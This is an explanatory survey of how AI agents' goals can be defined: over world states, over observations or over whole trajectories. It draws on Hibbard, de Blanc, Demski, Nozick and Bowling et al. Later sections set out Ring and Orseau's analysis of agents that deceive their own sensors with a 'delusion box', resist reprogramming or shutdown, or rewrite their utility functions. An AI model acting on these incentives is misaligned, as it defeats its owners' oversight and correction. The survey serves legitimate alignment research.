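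$$u(h)=P(s_t=g_{t-1}\mid h,q_0).$$

If the agent watches $s$, it can be certain of three guesses in every four and gets the fourth right half the time, so its long-run average is $(3+\tfrac12)/4=0.875$. If it keeps overriding the sensor, it loses track of $s$ and averages 0.5, even if it makes the display agree with every guess. If the utility compared guesses with the display instead, the same behaviour would get a perfect score.

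Hibbard says that he demonstrates his approach with examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The examples also make learning the model look easier than it is. No known algorithm finds the best program in general, so a practical agent must settle for a good one. Hibbard observes in a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Keeping only one model adds to the risk of acting on a wrong one. If one model has probability 0.51 and another 0.49, the agent evaluates its actions as though the second were certainly false.

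### Writing a goal before the model exists

In the example, the designer had to tell the agent which variable to score, but couldn't refer to it by name because the agent hadn't learned it yet. Hibbard's solution is a *specification*, a description that the agent later matches to something in its model. Here the specification is "the environment variable that is observed". His other example uses "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because the best model of that environment has exactly one such variable. If there were none, or two, the specification would not identify a goal.

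How hard it is to define a utility over world-states depends on what the designer knows about the environment. In chess she knows it completely, so she can program the model and define the utility on it directly. If she knew nothing about the environment, she couldn't write a model-based utility at all. The physical world falls between these extremes, because a designer knows that it contains people and buildings and can describe them in words, pictures or sounds. For example, a utility that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. *Model-based Utility Functions* assumes that some algorithm can do this matching but doesn't specify the details. If the agent finds no match, it either fails or keeps searching.

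This may be a reason to use rewards, which don't require the designer to describe anything in the agent's model. Hibbard replies that a signal that accurately indicates what the agent should do is already significant knowledge about the environment. That's true, but a teacher with a reward button can supply this knowledge case by case. Hibbard later moved towards learning from people, arguing in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that no set of rules adequately describes human values and that machines should learn those values statistically. His revised utility function evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another, to remove the agent's incentive to corrupt the source of the values it is learning.

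### When the agent replaces its model

Even if a goal matches the agent's model of the world at first, it may stop matching when the model changes. Suppose an agent knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, so its goal may refer to things the model doesn't contain. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains. He notes that a goal defined on sensory inputs would avoid the crisis, because the set of possible inputs stays the same. He rejects that option because designers care about the agent's effects on its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those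 effects.

His solution is to translate the goal. Let $O_0$ be the old set of states, $O_1$ the new one, and $U$ a utility function on $O_0$. If a map $\phi$ assigns each new state to an old state, or to a probability distribution over old states, the agent can score a new state by translating it with $\phi$ and taking the expected value of $U$.

To choose $\phi$, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction, called $\phi^{-1}$ although it needn't be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps should let either model simulate the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. Write $T_i^x$ for the matrix of state changes that model $i$ predicts after action $x$, and $A_i$ for the matrix of probabilities it gives to sensor readings.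 The method looks for maps that make

$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big)$$

small, together with the matching terms for simulating the old model with the new one. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the matrices.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five cells. He ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the best map it found translates the new cells like this:

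| Cell in the new model | Translation into the old model |
|---|---|
| First (left end) | First cell |
| Second | Second cell |
| Third (middle) | Second cell with probability 0.503, third cell with probability 0.496 |
| Fourth | Third cell |
| Fifth (right end) | Fourth cell |

The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, so the agent goes where most people would expect.

The right end is an easy case, because the agent can recognise it by sight. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells. The translated utility would then be 0.496 for the new third cell and 1 for the new fourth cell. The agent would stand in the fourth cell, which is right if the owner meant "next to the right-hand end" and wrong if she meant "third from the left". Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old model, so a utility function over that model's states can't record which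 one she meant. The map matches the models by structural similarity, so the result doesn't depend on her intention.

De Blanc presents the method as a starting point and calls it ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, and it requires too much computation for large ones.

### Variables in a human's model

The problem is hardest when the goal comes from a person, because the person also has a model. Wentworth uses the term *latent variables* for the quantities in that model that the person infers but doesn't observe. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent variables in this sense, since only light reaches a person's eyes. People mostly care about these variables, and they care about what the variables actually are, because they want others to be happy and not just to look happy.

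The two claims are hard to combine. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, and merely believing that they are wouldn't satisfy her. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to the variable her goal is about. An AI trying to help her could adopt her model, but then it would inherit her mistakes and may predict badly. If it uses a better model, her goal may not be defined in that model. Wentworth's *pointers problem* is to find what, if anything, in the world corresponds to the variables in someone's model, and to say what "corresponds" means.

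Asking people to judge outcomes directly doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks people to rank them. People rank worlds low when the news shows mass graves, but they miss killings that the pictures don't reveal. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. Letting people rank the AI's actions instead works only if they can predict the consequences, and someone from before modern science might not have a concept of genetic engineering.

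Wentworth argues against complete pessimism on the grounds that some concepts do refer to real patterns. An agent with a very different model of the world could still notice that trees occur in many places and that examining one tree tells it something about others. Successful predictions of this kind give the agent evidence that "tree" refers to something, while "ghost" has no such support. Many ordinary goals therefore seem possible to translate, but this isn't yet a method for translating them. It also doesn't determine what an agent should do about goals that fail to refer. The person who cares about ghosts may care about the dead in some other sense, or may drop the goal when she learns that ghosts don't exist, and her original utility function needn't determine which.

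### Utility on propositions

All these difficulties concern how to get from a description of the world to what someone values. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that the usual picture, which he calls *reductive utility*, makes this step needlessly hard. On this view, a "world" is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and utility is a function of worlds that a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. So if physics describes only quarks and someone values beauty, their utility function must include a way to detect beauty in arrangements of quarks.

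Demski prefers a version of decision theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns probabilities and values directly to *propositions*, such as "the floor is clean". A proposition needn't settle every fact, and the theory doesn't require complete worlds at all. It requires the values to fit together. If $V(A)$ is the value of proposition $A$, then for any further proposition $B$ that $A$ leaves open,

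$$V(A)=P(B\mid A)\,V(A\wedge B)+P(\neg B\mid A)\,V(A\wedge\neg B).$$

For example, suppose the cleaning robot gives "the floor is clean" a value of 0.9 before it has ever heard of bacteria. When it learns about them, it can split the proposition in two. It might decide that a clean floor has a 0.2 probability of harboring harmful bacteria, and give a clean floor a value of 0.5 with them and 1 without them. The weighted average is still 0.9, so the robot could have a goal about floors without knowing about bacteria or quarks.

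This seems closer to how people think, but the rule allows too much. Values of 0.1 for the floor with bacteria and 1.1 for the floor without them also average to 0.9. Coherence limits how the robot may extend its goal to a new distinction, but it isn't enough to identify the extension the owner would want. Vanessa Kosoy makes a related criticism in her review of Demski's post. She agrees the problem of ontology is real, but thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker theory offers at most a hint of a solution until someone specifies the language of the propositions and how their values change with evidence. She also thinks one can solve the problem while keeping utility functions, and gives her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, as an example, though she concedes that it has caveats. More simply, a designer can define a state-based utility function over floors and papers instead of microscopic physics,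 and the agent can treat any finer physics it learns as an explanation of how floors and papers behave.

Demski's other complaint concerns computability. Suppose pressing a button is worth 10 on any day, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that reads a record of the whole future can output 10 once it finds a press, but if there is no press it will search forever. The utility of a complete world is therefore uncomputable. An agent that assigns values to propositions may not need it. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button and $2^{-(t+1)}$ to first pressing it on day $t$, counting from 1. After $n$ days without a press, the probability that it will ever press is $1/(1+2^n)$, so the expected utility is

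$$\frac{20}{1+2^n}-10.$$

This is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and about −7.8 after three. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent presses it immediately.

Kosoy replies that the calculation works only because the probabilities are convenient. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on day $n$ exactly if the program halts at step $n$. A computer can calculate the probability of any finite record of presses, but no algorithm can calculate to arbitrary accuracy the probability that the button is ever pressed, because that is the probability that a random program halts. She also doubts that agents need uncomputable utilities. Demski hopes to handle such cases with *logical induction*, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to claims it hasn't proved. He admits, however, that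 where delay has real benefits, such an agent could go on believing that it will press the button and never do so.

In a later comment, Demski conceded that he had combined three separate claims into a false dichotomy: that beliefs can be about propositions, that utilities can be too, and that uncomputable utilities are then more natural. The first two can be right even if the third isn't, and neither supports goals about observations, since a proposition can be about a floor that nobody will ever see. They do weaken the case for valuing only the state of the world at a moment, because a proposition can describe a whole course of events ("someone eventually presses the button") as well as a state ("the floor is clean").

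## The case for goals over whole trajectories

Defenders of trajectory goals think that two courses of events can end in the same state but differ in value. A robot's owner may have her neighbour's ladder in her garage because he lent it to her, or because the robot took it while he was away. A room may be tidy at six o'clock whether or not the robot obeyed an instruction to stay out until five. The better course is better because someone kept a promise, respected a right or followed an instruction. A function of the final state misses this difference unless that state contains some trace of it.

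### How people came to have what they have

The best-known version of this view in political philosophy comes from Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*. On his theory, you are entitled to something if you acquired it justly when nobody owned it, or if someone entitled to it transferred it to you justly. A further principle covers the repair of past injustices. A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold. Nozick calls such principles *historical* and contrasts them with *end-result* or *end-state* principles, which judge a distribution only by who has how much. If a thief's victims had given him the goods he stole, everyone would hold exactly what they hold now, but he isn't entitled to the goods because his victims didn't give them to him.

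The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates the contrast with three ways of dividing income among three people:

| Distribution | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| Second | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| Third | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

Someone who wants the largest total picks the second distribution, and an egalitarian picks the first. But suppose that in the second, B has enslaved A and employs C as overseer, while in the third A is free. This matters, and the table leaves it out. A fuller description of the current state would include the slavery, though, because it is still going on. The thief is a better example of why history matters, because his crime may be over and forgotten.

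Nozick adds that an end-result principle doesn't become historical just because it covers many moments. A planner who gives someone more this year to make up for a poor year before still considers only amounts. A table of those amounts over time might show that money moved from A to B, but not whether B stole it. Historical principles therefore need a record of actions as well as states, which is one reason to include actions in a trajectory.

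History doesn't always seem decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who seize a government built on murder and plunder, then have a change of heart and use its power only to protect everyone's rights. Their government's legitimacy seems to depend mainly on how it behaves now.

Nozick's most famous argument is that end-state principles conflict with freedom. Suppose a society has a just distribution, by any standard, and a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play basketball. He gains \$250,000, and the distribution no longer fits the pattern, although everyone acted voluntarily. Someone has to keep interfering to restore it. John Rawls replied that principles of justice apply to a society's basic institutions, so people earn their money knowing what taxes they will owe. Under Rawls's rules, too, what Chamberlain may keep depends on what he did.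 But Rawls thinks history matters because rules that honour past actions can be part of a system that serves the worst-off, whereas Nozick thinks it matters in itself. A designer who agrees with Rawls could give an agent a goal about results and hope that it keeps its promises to achieve them. But such an agent has no reason to keep a promise when it expects better results from breaking it.

### Whether the order of good and bad times matters

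A similar question arises within a single life. Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, compares a life that starts in deprivation and ends in success with one that starts happily and ends in misery. Even if the two lives contained the same total of momentary well-being, most people would probably prefer the one that improves. Dorsey (2015) uses the name *shape of a life hypothesis* for the claim that rising lives are better. If this claim is true, the value of a life isn't simply the sum of the values of its moments.

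Velleman also points out that after reading a biography's chapters on a happy childhood, we still think the life could turn out as badly as any other. On the additive view we would be wrong, because every happy year of childhood would permanently raise the lowest value that the whole life could have.

Velleman doesn't think timing alone explains the preference for lives that improve. If a politician could have ten successful years in his thirties or in his fifties, and knew nothing else about his life, he might not care which. But he would care whether those years came after a long rise or just before a collapse. Velleman's other example compares a life in which ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce and a happy second marriage with one in which the same ten years lead to happiness with the first spouse. Even if each moment is equally good in both lives, the second may be better, because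 the bad years contributed to the later happiness.

One objection is that people don't hold the totals equal, and may imagine that the joys and miseries of adulthood are more intense than those of childhood. Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, calls people who defend the additive view *atomists* and their opponents *holists*. The holists disagree about where the extra value belongs. Velleman assigns it to the life as a whole, while Dorsey and Antti Kauppinen think that later success can make an earlier moment better than it seemed at the time. *When the Shape of a Life Matters* criticises an argument for values that belong to no particular moment, and holds that one kind of shape can be good or bad for us at particular moments. This disagreement makes little difference to what an agent's goal should be defined over, because a function of the state at one moment can't determine that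 moment's value if the value depends on what happens twenty years later.

Not every preference about shape needs a memory of the past, however. Some philosophers, including Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm, think that improvement is good in itself. In the simplest version of their view, a gain in well-being earns a bonus proportional to its size, and a loss carries a matching penalty. If $v_t$ is well-being in period $t$ and $g$ is the size of the bonus, the value of the life is

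$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t+g\sum_{t=2}^{T}(v_t-v_{t-1})=\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t+g\,(v_T-v_1).$$

With $g=\tfrac12$, a life with well-being 1, 2, 3 is worth 7, and one with the reverse order, 3, 2, 1, is worth 5. But each bonus depends only on two neighbouring periods, so a designer could implement it as an ordinary reward for moving from one state to the next.

Fletcher himself thinks that well-being at the end of life counts for more than well-being at any other point. He supports this with examples of lives cut short by accidents, where a rising life still seems better than a falling one, even if no story connects its parts and neither person reaches old age. In a simple version, the last period gets an extra weight $g$, so the value is $\sum_t v_t+g v_T$. If two lives begin at the same level, this formula ranks them as the improvement view does, so it doesn't need a record of the middle of the life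 either. Velleman's marriage example does need that record, because the value of present happiness depends on what the couple went through to reach it.

### A goal that includes remaining under control

The distinction matters in AI alignment because it affects whether an agent will accept correction. An agent that does lets people shut it down or change its goals. It doesn't disable its off switch, press the switch itself or persuade people to press it. A goal that concerns only the distant future gives an agent a reason to resist being shut down, because it can't bring that future about once it is off.

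Some alignment researchers therefore propose agents that care about how things happen as well as how they end. Take an AI that makes paperclips. It could score each plan twice, once for how many paperclips there will eventually be and once for how well the plan fits the description "people remain in control", and then average the scores. Suppose one plan locks people out of the factory for a year, makes 100 tonnes of paperclips and then hands back control. Another leaves people in control throughout and makes 60 tonnes. Let 100 tonnes score 1 and 60 tonnes score 0.6, and give the two scores equal weight:

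| Plan | Paperclips | People remain in control | Average | Average if the second score is for people ending up in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock people out for a year | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Leave people in control | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The agent leaves people in control if its goal concerns the whole course of events, but denies them control if its goal concerns only who is in control at the end.

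This also gives the agent a reason not to rewrite its own goal. A plan to remove its concern for human control would lead to people losing control, so it scores badly by the agent's current standards. The second preference doesn't stop the agent from planning ahead either. People, for example, care about both results and conduct and can still plan well enough to invent rocket engines.

The proposal requires the agent to learn what "people remain in control" means, and the agent's concept may fail in situations unlike any it learned from. An average also allows trade-offs, so if the score for paperclips has no upper limit, enough of them will outweigh any loss of control. A trajectory goal can just as easily favour histories in which nobody ever switches the agent off. Defining goals over trajectories makes it possible to value correction, but the designer must still write that value into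 the goal, and training may or may not preserve it.

### When a trajectory goal is a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning usually represents goals as sums of Markov rewards, so it matters which trajectory goals such sums can represent. The computer scientist Richard Sutton answered with the *reward hypothesis*, which says that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* counts the hypothesis among the assumptions that have shaped the field. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which preferences make it true.

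They begin with preferences over lotteries of interaction histories. If these satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, there is a utility $u$ on histories. Paying the agent for each step's change in $u$ again turns this utility into a sum of rewards, but a real agent may not be able to remember the whole history that those rewards can depend on. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about time. Let $x$ be a single step, and let $F$ and $G$ be two possible futures. The axiom requires that

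$$u(xF)-u(xG)=\gamma(x)\,[u(F)-u(G)],\qquad 0\le\gamma(x)\le1.$$

Putting $x$ before two futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but can't enlarge or reverse it. The factor $\gamma(x)$ depends only on $x$. If we let $G$ be the empty history, which has utility 0, the equation becomes

$$u(xF)=r(x)+\gamma(x)\,u(F),$$

where $r(x)$ is the utility of $x$ alone. This is a Markov reward with a discount factor that can vary from step to step.

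A preference for keeping promises can violate this axiom. Suppose that in the morning a robot either promises to deliver a parcel that evening or says nothing. Its evening observations are the same either way. The owner wants it to deliver the parcel if it promised to, and to stay at home otherwise. The first preference requires delivering to be better than staying, and the second requires the opposite. Since $\gamma$ can't be negative, no Markov reward on the robot's observations and actions represents both. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract case, in which an agent should take a different action in each of two states but may choose which action to take in which state.

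Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, study preferences over trajectories of states. They add one of three conditions to the usual four:

| Added condition | What it forbids | Utility of a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about time | Any number for each trajectory |
| Memorylessness | Letting the past decide which of two futures is better | $u(xF)=r(x)+m(x)u(F)$, with $m(x)>0$ |
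| Additivity | Letting the past decide which future is better or how much the difference matters | $u(xF)=r(x)+u(F)$ |
| Path-obliviousness | Caring about the route between the first and last states | $\Phi(\text{last state})-\Phi(\text{first state})$ |

The second row follows because only the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. If the agent ranks lotteries over futures the same way before and after $x$, its utilities can differ only in those two respects, given by $r(x)$ and $m(x)$. For example, suppose sending party invitations in the morning makes an evening's cleaning three times as valuable. The robot should clean whether or not it sent invitations, so it needn't remember the morning. But no single reward for cleaning works, because cleaning is worth 3 if the robot sent invitations and 1 if it didn't.

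Additivity rules out such multipliers by requiring that, if a coin toss will decide between two futures, the agent must not care which of them has $x$ put before it. Bowling and colleagues prove that additivity is their time axiom with $\gamma$ fixed at 1, and that allowing $\gamma$ to exceed 1 gives memorylessness.

Path-obliviousness is the strictest of these conditions and corresponds to caring only about results. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the example of chess, where a win counts the same however the player achieves it. In gymnastics, by contrast, the judges score the whole performance. Still, some goals about how things happen are additive. For example, a penalty for destroying the owner's papers is a Markov reward, because the current state shows whether the papers are there to destroy.

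### What the other four axioms exclude

The usual four conditions also exclude some trajectory goals that people might want. Completeness forbids having no preference between two options, which is different from finding them equally good. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* suggests building useful agents that lack some preferences, so that they won't resist shutdown. Such an agent would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. It could prefer more useful work to less, but would have no preference between being shut down on Tuesday and being shut down on Friday.

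Indifference can't replace a lack of preference between runs of different lengths. If the agent found Tuesday and Friday equally good, any small improvement to the Friday run would give it a reason to prefer Friday. A small improvement needn't have that effect on an agent that doesn't rank the two runs at all. The proposal also needs a rule for choosing between unranked options, because a lack of preference doesn't settle what the agent will do when it must choose.

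Transitivity forbids circular preferences. Independence forbids a preference from reversing when the same chance of a third option is added to both sides, and some limits on average behaviour break this rule. Suppose the owner wants as many clean rooms as possible, but no more than half a breakage on average. A careful plan cleans one room and breaks nothing, while a hasty plan cleans three rooms and causes one breakage. The owner prefers the careful plan because the hasty one exceeds her limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot follows the plan she picks or the careful plan. If she picks the hasty plan, the robot averages two clean rooms and half a breakage, which is within her limit, so she now prefers the hasty plan.

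Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with constraints like this don't always fit their account of goals and purposes. One could equally conclude that their account is too narrow. But it is odd that, under the owner's limit, whether a breakage is acceptable depends on how careful the robot would have been if the coin had landed the other way.

Continuity excludes absolute prohibitions. Suppose an agent puts keeping a promise above everything else. If the promise is kept, it prefers great success to modest success, and it prefers either to breaking the promise. Continuity requires some gamble between great success and a broken promise to be exactly as good as modest success with the promise kept. But the agent rejects every gamble with any chance of a broken promise, and when there is no such chance it strictly prefers great success, so no gamble is exactly as good. A rule that human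 control takes priority over any number of paperclips violates continuity in the same way. Designers can use a very large penalty instead, but an agent will still accept a small enough risk of incurring it.

### Putting the past into the state

The standard reply to preferences that violate the time axiom is to change what counts as a state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention this remedy for goals that the current state doesn't capture. In the parcel example, the designer splits the evening state in two, depending on whether the robot made a promise, and rewards delivery if it did and staying at home if it didn't.

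For a larger example, suppose the goal is to visit room A and then room B in a building with ten rooms. The designer gives the robot a memory with three possible values: it hasn't yet visited A, it has visited A but not yet B, or it has finished. A state is now a room together with a memory value, which makes thirty combinations. Two never occur, because the robot can't be in A without having visited A, and it has finished if it reaches B after A. That leaves 28 states, 18 more than the original ten. The designer gives a reward of 1 for the step that completes the task and nothing for any other step. The third memory value is necessary if the robot keeps running after it finishes. If the memory returned to its first value at B instead, the robot could collect more reward by walking from A to B repeatedly.

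The amount of memory the robot needs depends on how much of the past matters. To visit $k$ rooms in a fixed order, it needs $k+1$ memory values. If it may visit them in any order, it has to remember which ones it has already visited, and there are $2^k$ possible sets. For twenty rooms, that is just over a million memory values, compared with 21 for a fixed order.

Applying Nozick's historical theory of justice takes less memory than its name suggests. Who is entitled to something after a transfer depends on who was entitled to it before and on whether the transfer was just, so a register of rightful owners can replace most of the history. A theft changes who holds an object but not who is listed as its owner. With three people and five objects, the register has $3^5=243$ possible states. The register may not be enough for repairing old injustices. Nozick asks how far back one must go and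 what one owes to the descendants of victims, and answering may require knowing what would have happened without the injustice, which a list of current owners doesn't show.

If every detail of the past might matter, the state has to contain the entire history. A robot with ten possible observations and five actions has fifty possibilities at each step, or about $10^{34}$ possible histories after twenty steps. No state occurs twice in a run, because the history keeps getting longer, so the robot can learn from experience only if it can recognise that different histories are similar. Wyeth and Hutter accept this difficulty in their 2025 extension of AIXI, where utility may depend on the whole interaction history.

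Bowling and colleagues allow the reward to depend on what the designer observes, so an owner who heard the promise can reward the robot for keeping it. But the robot still can't choose the right action in the evening unless it remembers the promise or observes something that reveals it.

The reply doesn't show that only states matter, because if the state can include any fact about the past, every trajectory goal is state-based, and we learn little about a goal by calling it that. If the description of a distribution listed the rightful owner of each holding, Nozick could accept a principle that judged distributions by that description, and the principle would still be historical. In a deterministic world whose laws also run backwards, the complete physical state at the end determines everything that happened before, so one could in principle write any historical goal as a function of that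 state. But the function would be no use to a designer, because it would have to reconstruct a promise from the positions of particles years later.

The reply is most useful when a designer knows in advance what the agent has to remember. The goal "people remain in control" needs only one extra bit, which changes permanently if they ever lose control, so the number of states at most doubles. The designer still has to define losing control and decide where to store the bit, since a robot that can wipe its log may be able to overwrite the bit too.

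## Whether an agent gains by deceiving its own sensors

A robot that can overwrite its log can probably interfere with its camera too. Whether it gains by doing so depends on what its goal is defined over and on whether it judges its plans by the goal it has now or by whatever goal it will have later.

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem by giving an AIXI-like agent a *delusion box*. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, and it can rewrite anything the agent is about to observe. Each action has two parts: one affects the world outside the box, and the other is a program $d_t$ for the box to run. If the outside world sends the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

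$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

The box starts with a program that changes nothing. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be as confident that the box exists as their arguments require. A photograph in front of the cleaning robot's lens is a delusion box that can show only one image.

### Four agents with a delusion box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan in the same way and differ only in what earns them utility and how they weigh the future:

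| Agent | What earns utility | Weight on the future | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward agent | The reward in each observation, from 0 to 1 | Equal weight up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that show the goal, counted once | Halves with each step of delay | Yes |
| Prediction-seeker | Each observation it predicts correctly | Equal weight up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
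| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | All weight on one future step | Not consistently |

The reward agent can set the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let $r$ be the average reward it would get honestly if the box exists. Using the box earns at least $p$ per step, since the agent gets 1 if the box exists and can't get less than 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone earns at most $pr+(1-p)$, which generously assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

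$$p>pr+(1-p),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is 2/3. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91, so a higher reward for honest work delays the deception but doesn't prevent it. The agent may also start much sooner. If it expects 0.5 from honest work whether or not the box exists, and loses no reward by trying to program a box that doesn't exist, any positive $p$ is enough.

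The goal-seeker benefits from the box because it is faster than honest work. Suppose $n$ observations are enough to satisfy its goal, but producing them honestly takes $l$ steps. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. Because utility halves with each step, the box is worth at least $p\,2^{-n}$ and honest work is worth $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box whenever $p>2^{n-l}$. If a single image of a clean floor satisfies the goal and scrubbing takes eight steps, the threshold is $2^{-7}$, or 1/128, so an agent that is only 1% confident that the box exists would use it.

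The prediction-seeker uses the box because its own program is easier to predict than the world. A predictor of this kind makes roughly $-\log_2\rho$ mistakes before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability $\rho$, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose all worlds that contain a box have a combined prior of $2^{-10}$, while the actual world has a prior of $2^{-500}$. The agent needs about 10 mistakes to become confident that there is a box, and about 500 to learn how the actual world works. It can therefore set the box to show the same thing forever, and predict that perfectly, long before it understands the world.

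A knowledge-seeking agent has an incentive not to deceive its own sensors. It gains from observations that eliminate hypotheses, and it learns almost nothing from a delusion box, which replaces its observations with the output of a program it wrote itself. At most, it learns that the box exists. To learn about the world outside, it has to let real observations through.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", because most of them are not formally proved. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker applies to a version that already knows the true environment, though they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But someone who wants a clean floor needs an agent with that goal, and *Model-based Utility Functions* reasonably objects that knowledge-seeking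 is too specialised to replace the goals people want to give machines.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

A reward agent with a working delusion box already gets the maximum reward, so it can lose reward only if something stops it from using the box. Ring and Orseau examine this possibility by letting the environment read and change the agent's program. In their simplest case, the program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box report a reward of 0. The box changes only the reward, so the original program still receives accurate information about the world.

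Ring and Orseau compare the reward agent with a *survival agent*, which earns 1 whenever its program is intact and 0 otherwise. The best reward agent earns the same, because it uses the box to get 1 at every step until the simpleton replaces it. The two agents also have the same horizon, so they choose the same actions. If the robot has 100 steps left and its owner reprograms it after 40, it earns 40 instead of 100, however clean the floor is, so it has a reason to stop her. The equivalence between the two agents holds for an optimal agent in a special case, but Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect learning agents to approach the same behaviour.

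The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have a harder choice, because they must replace their observations to benefit from the box, and then they can't see danger coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first look for a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and use the box once it reaches one. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its program, but it gains nothing from an intact program unless it keeps learning.

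Concern for survival can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose the environment deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough bad experiences, the agent never takes that action again, so it can't find out whether the action has become harmless.

### What changes when the goal takes account of actions

The box is attractive to the goal-seeker because the agent's utility depends only on observations. Programming the box is an action, so it appears in the interaction history even if the resulting images look perfect. Suppose the designer counts the goal as achieved only if the observations show it and every program sent to the box so far has left the observations unchanged. Altering the observations with the box is then worth 0, while eight steps of scrubbing are worth $2^{-8}$, so the agent scrubs, however confident it is that the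 box exists.

This is an observation-utility function in Dewey's sense. No command in a real robot is labeled "program the box", so the designer would need something like the induced history utility to tell which commands deceive the sensors.

*Model-based Utility Functions* argues that its results are compatible with Ring and Orseau's because their agents' utilities depend only on observations. That is true of the reward agent and the goal-seeker, but not quite of the prediction-seeker. The prediction-seeker bases its predictions on its whole record, including the program it sent to the box, and knowing that program makes the output easy to predict. The knowledge-seeker also takes account of its actions, but this gives it a reason to leave the box alone. If it ignored its actions when measuring how surprising its observations were, it might mistake a long, irregular sequence that it had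 written into the box for a discovery. Including actions in the domain therefore allows a utility function to penalise deception, but not every such function does.

### Present and future utility functions

An agent could also tamper with its utility function. Dewey argues that an agent has no motive to do this if it evaluates possible futures with its current utility function. A future in which it has replaced its goal with an easier one scores badly by its current goal, even if that future would score well by the new one.

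Let $U_0$ be the agent's present utility function, and let $U_h$ be the function it would have at the end of history $h$. Two agents with the same $U_0$ might evaluate a policy $\pi$ differently:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,U_0(h)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,U_h(h).$$

Suppose the cleaning robot can scrub the floor, which works with probability 0.9, or put a photograph in front of its camera lens. It can also leave the dirt and rewrite its utility function to assign a value of 1 to everything. The camera is accurate, and the robot's record shows which plan it followed.

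| What the goal scores | Function that evaluates the future | Scrub | Photograph | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image | Present | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| The image | Future | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| The floor | Present | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| The floor | Future | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The robot chooses to scrub only if its goal concerns the floor and it evaluates plans with its present utility function. Using the present function removes the motive for rewriting the goal, whatever the goal is about, but a robot whose goal is to obtain a certain image still has a motive to deceive the camera. Dewey's argument therefore covers sensor tampering only when the utility function gives a low score to histories that contain it. He similarly allows that an agent might alter its utility function if that function directly assigns value to the alteration.

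### Objections to Dewey's argument

Tyler and Welch (2011) discussed Dewey's paper in an internet newsgroup while he was still revising it. Curt Welch agreed that reward-maximisers would wirehead, but thought Dewey's alternative was just another reward-maximiser. He argued that any real machine of this kind must contain hardware that calculates expected utility, so one can regard it as two machines, one that produces a number and one that chooses actions to maximise it. A sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it can tamper with the part that produces the number.

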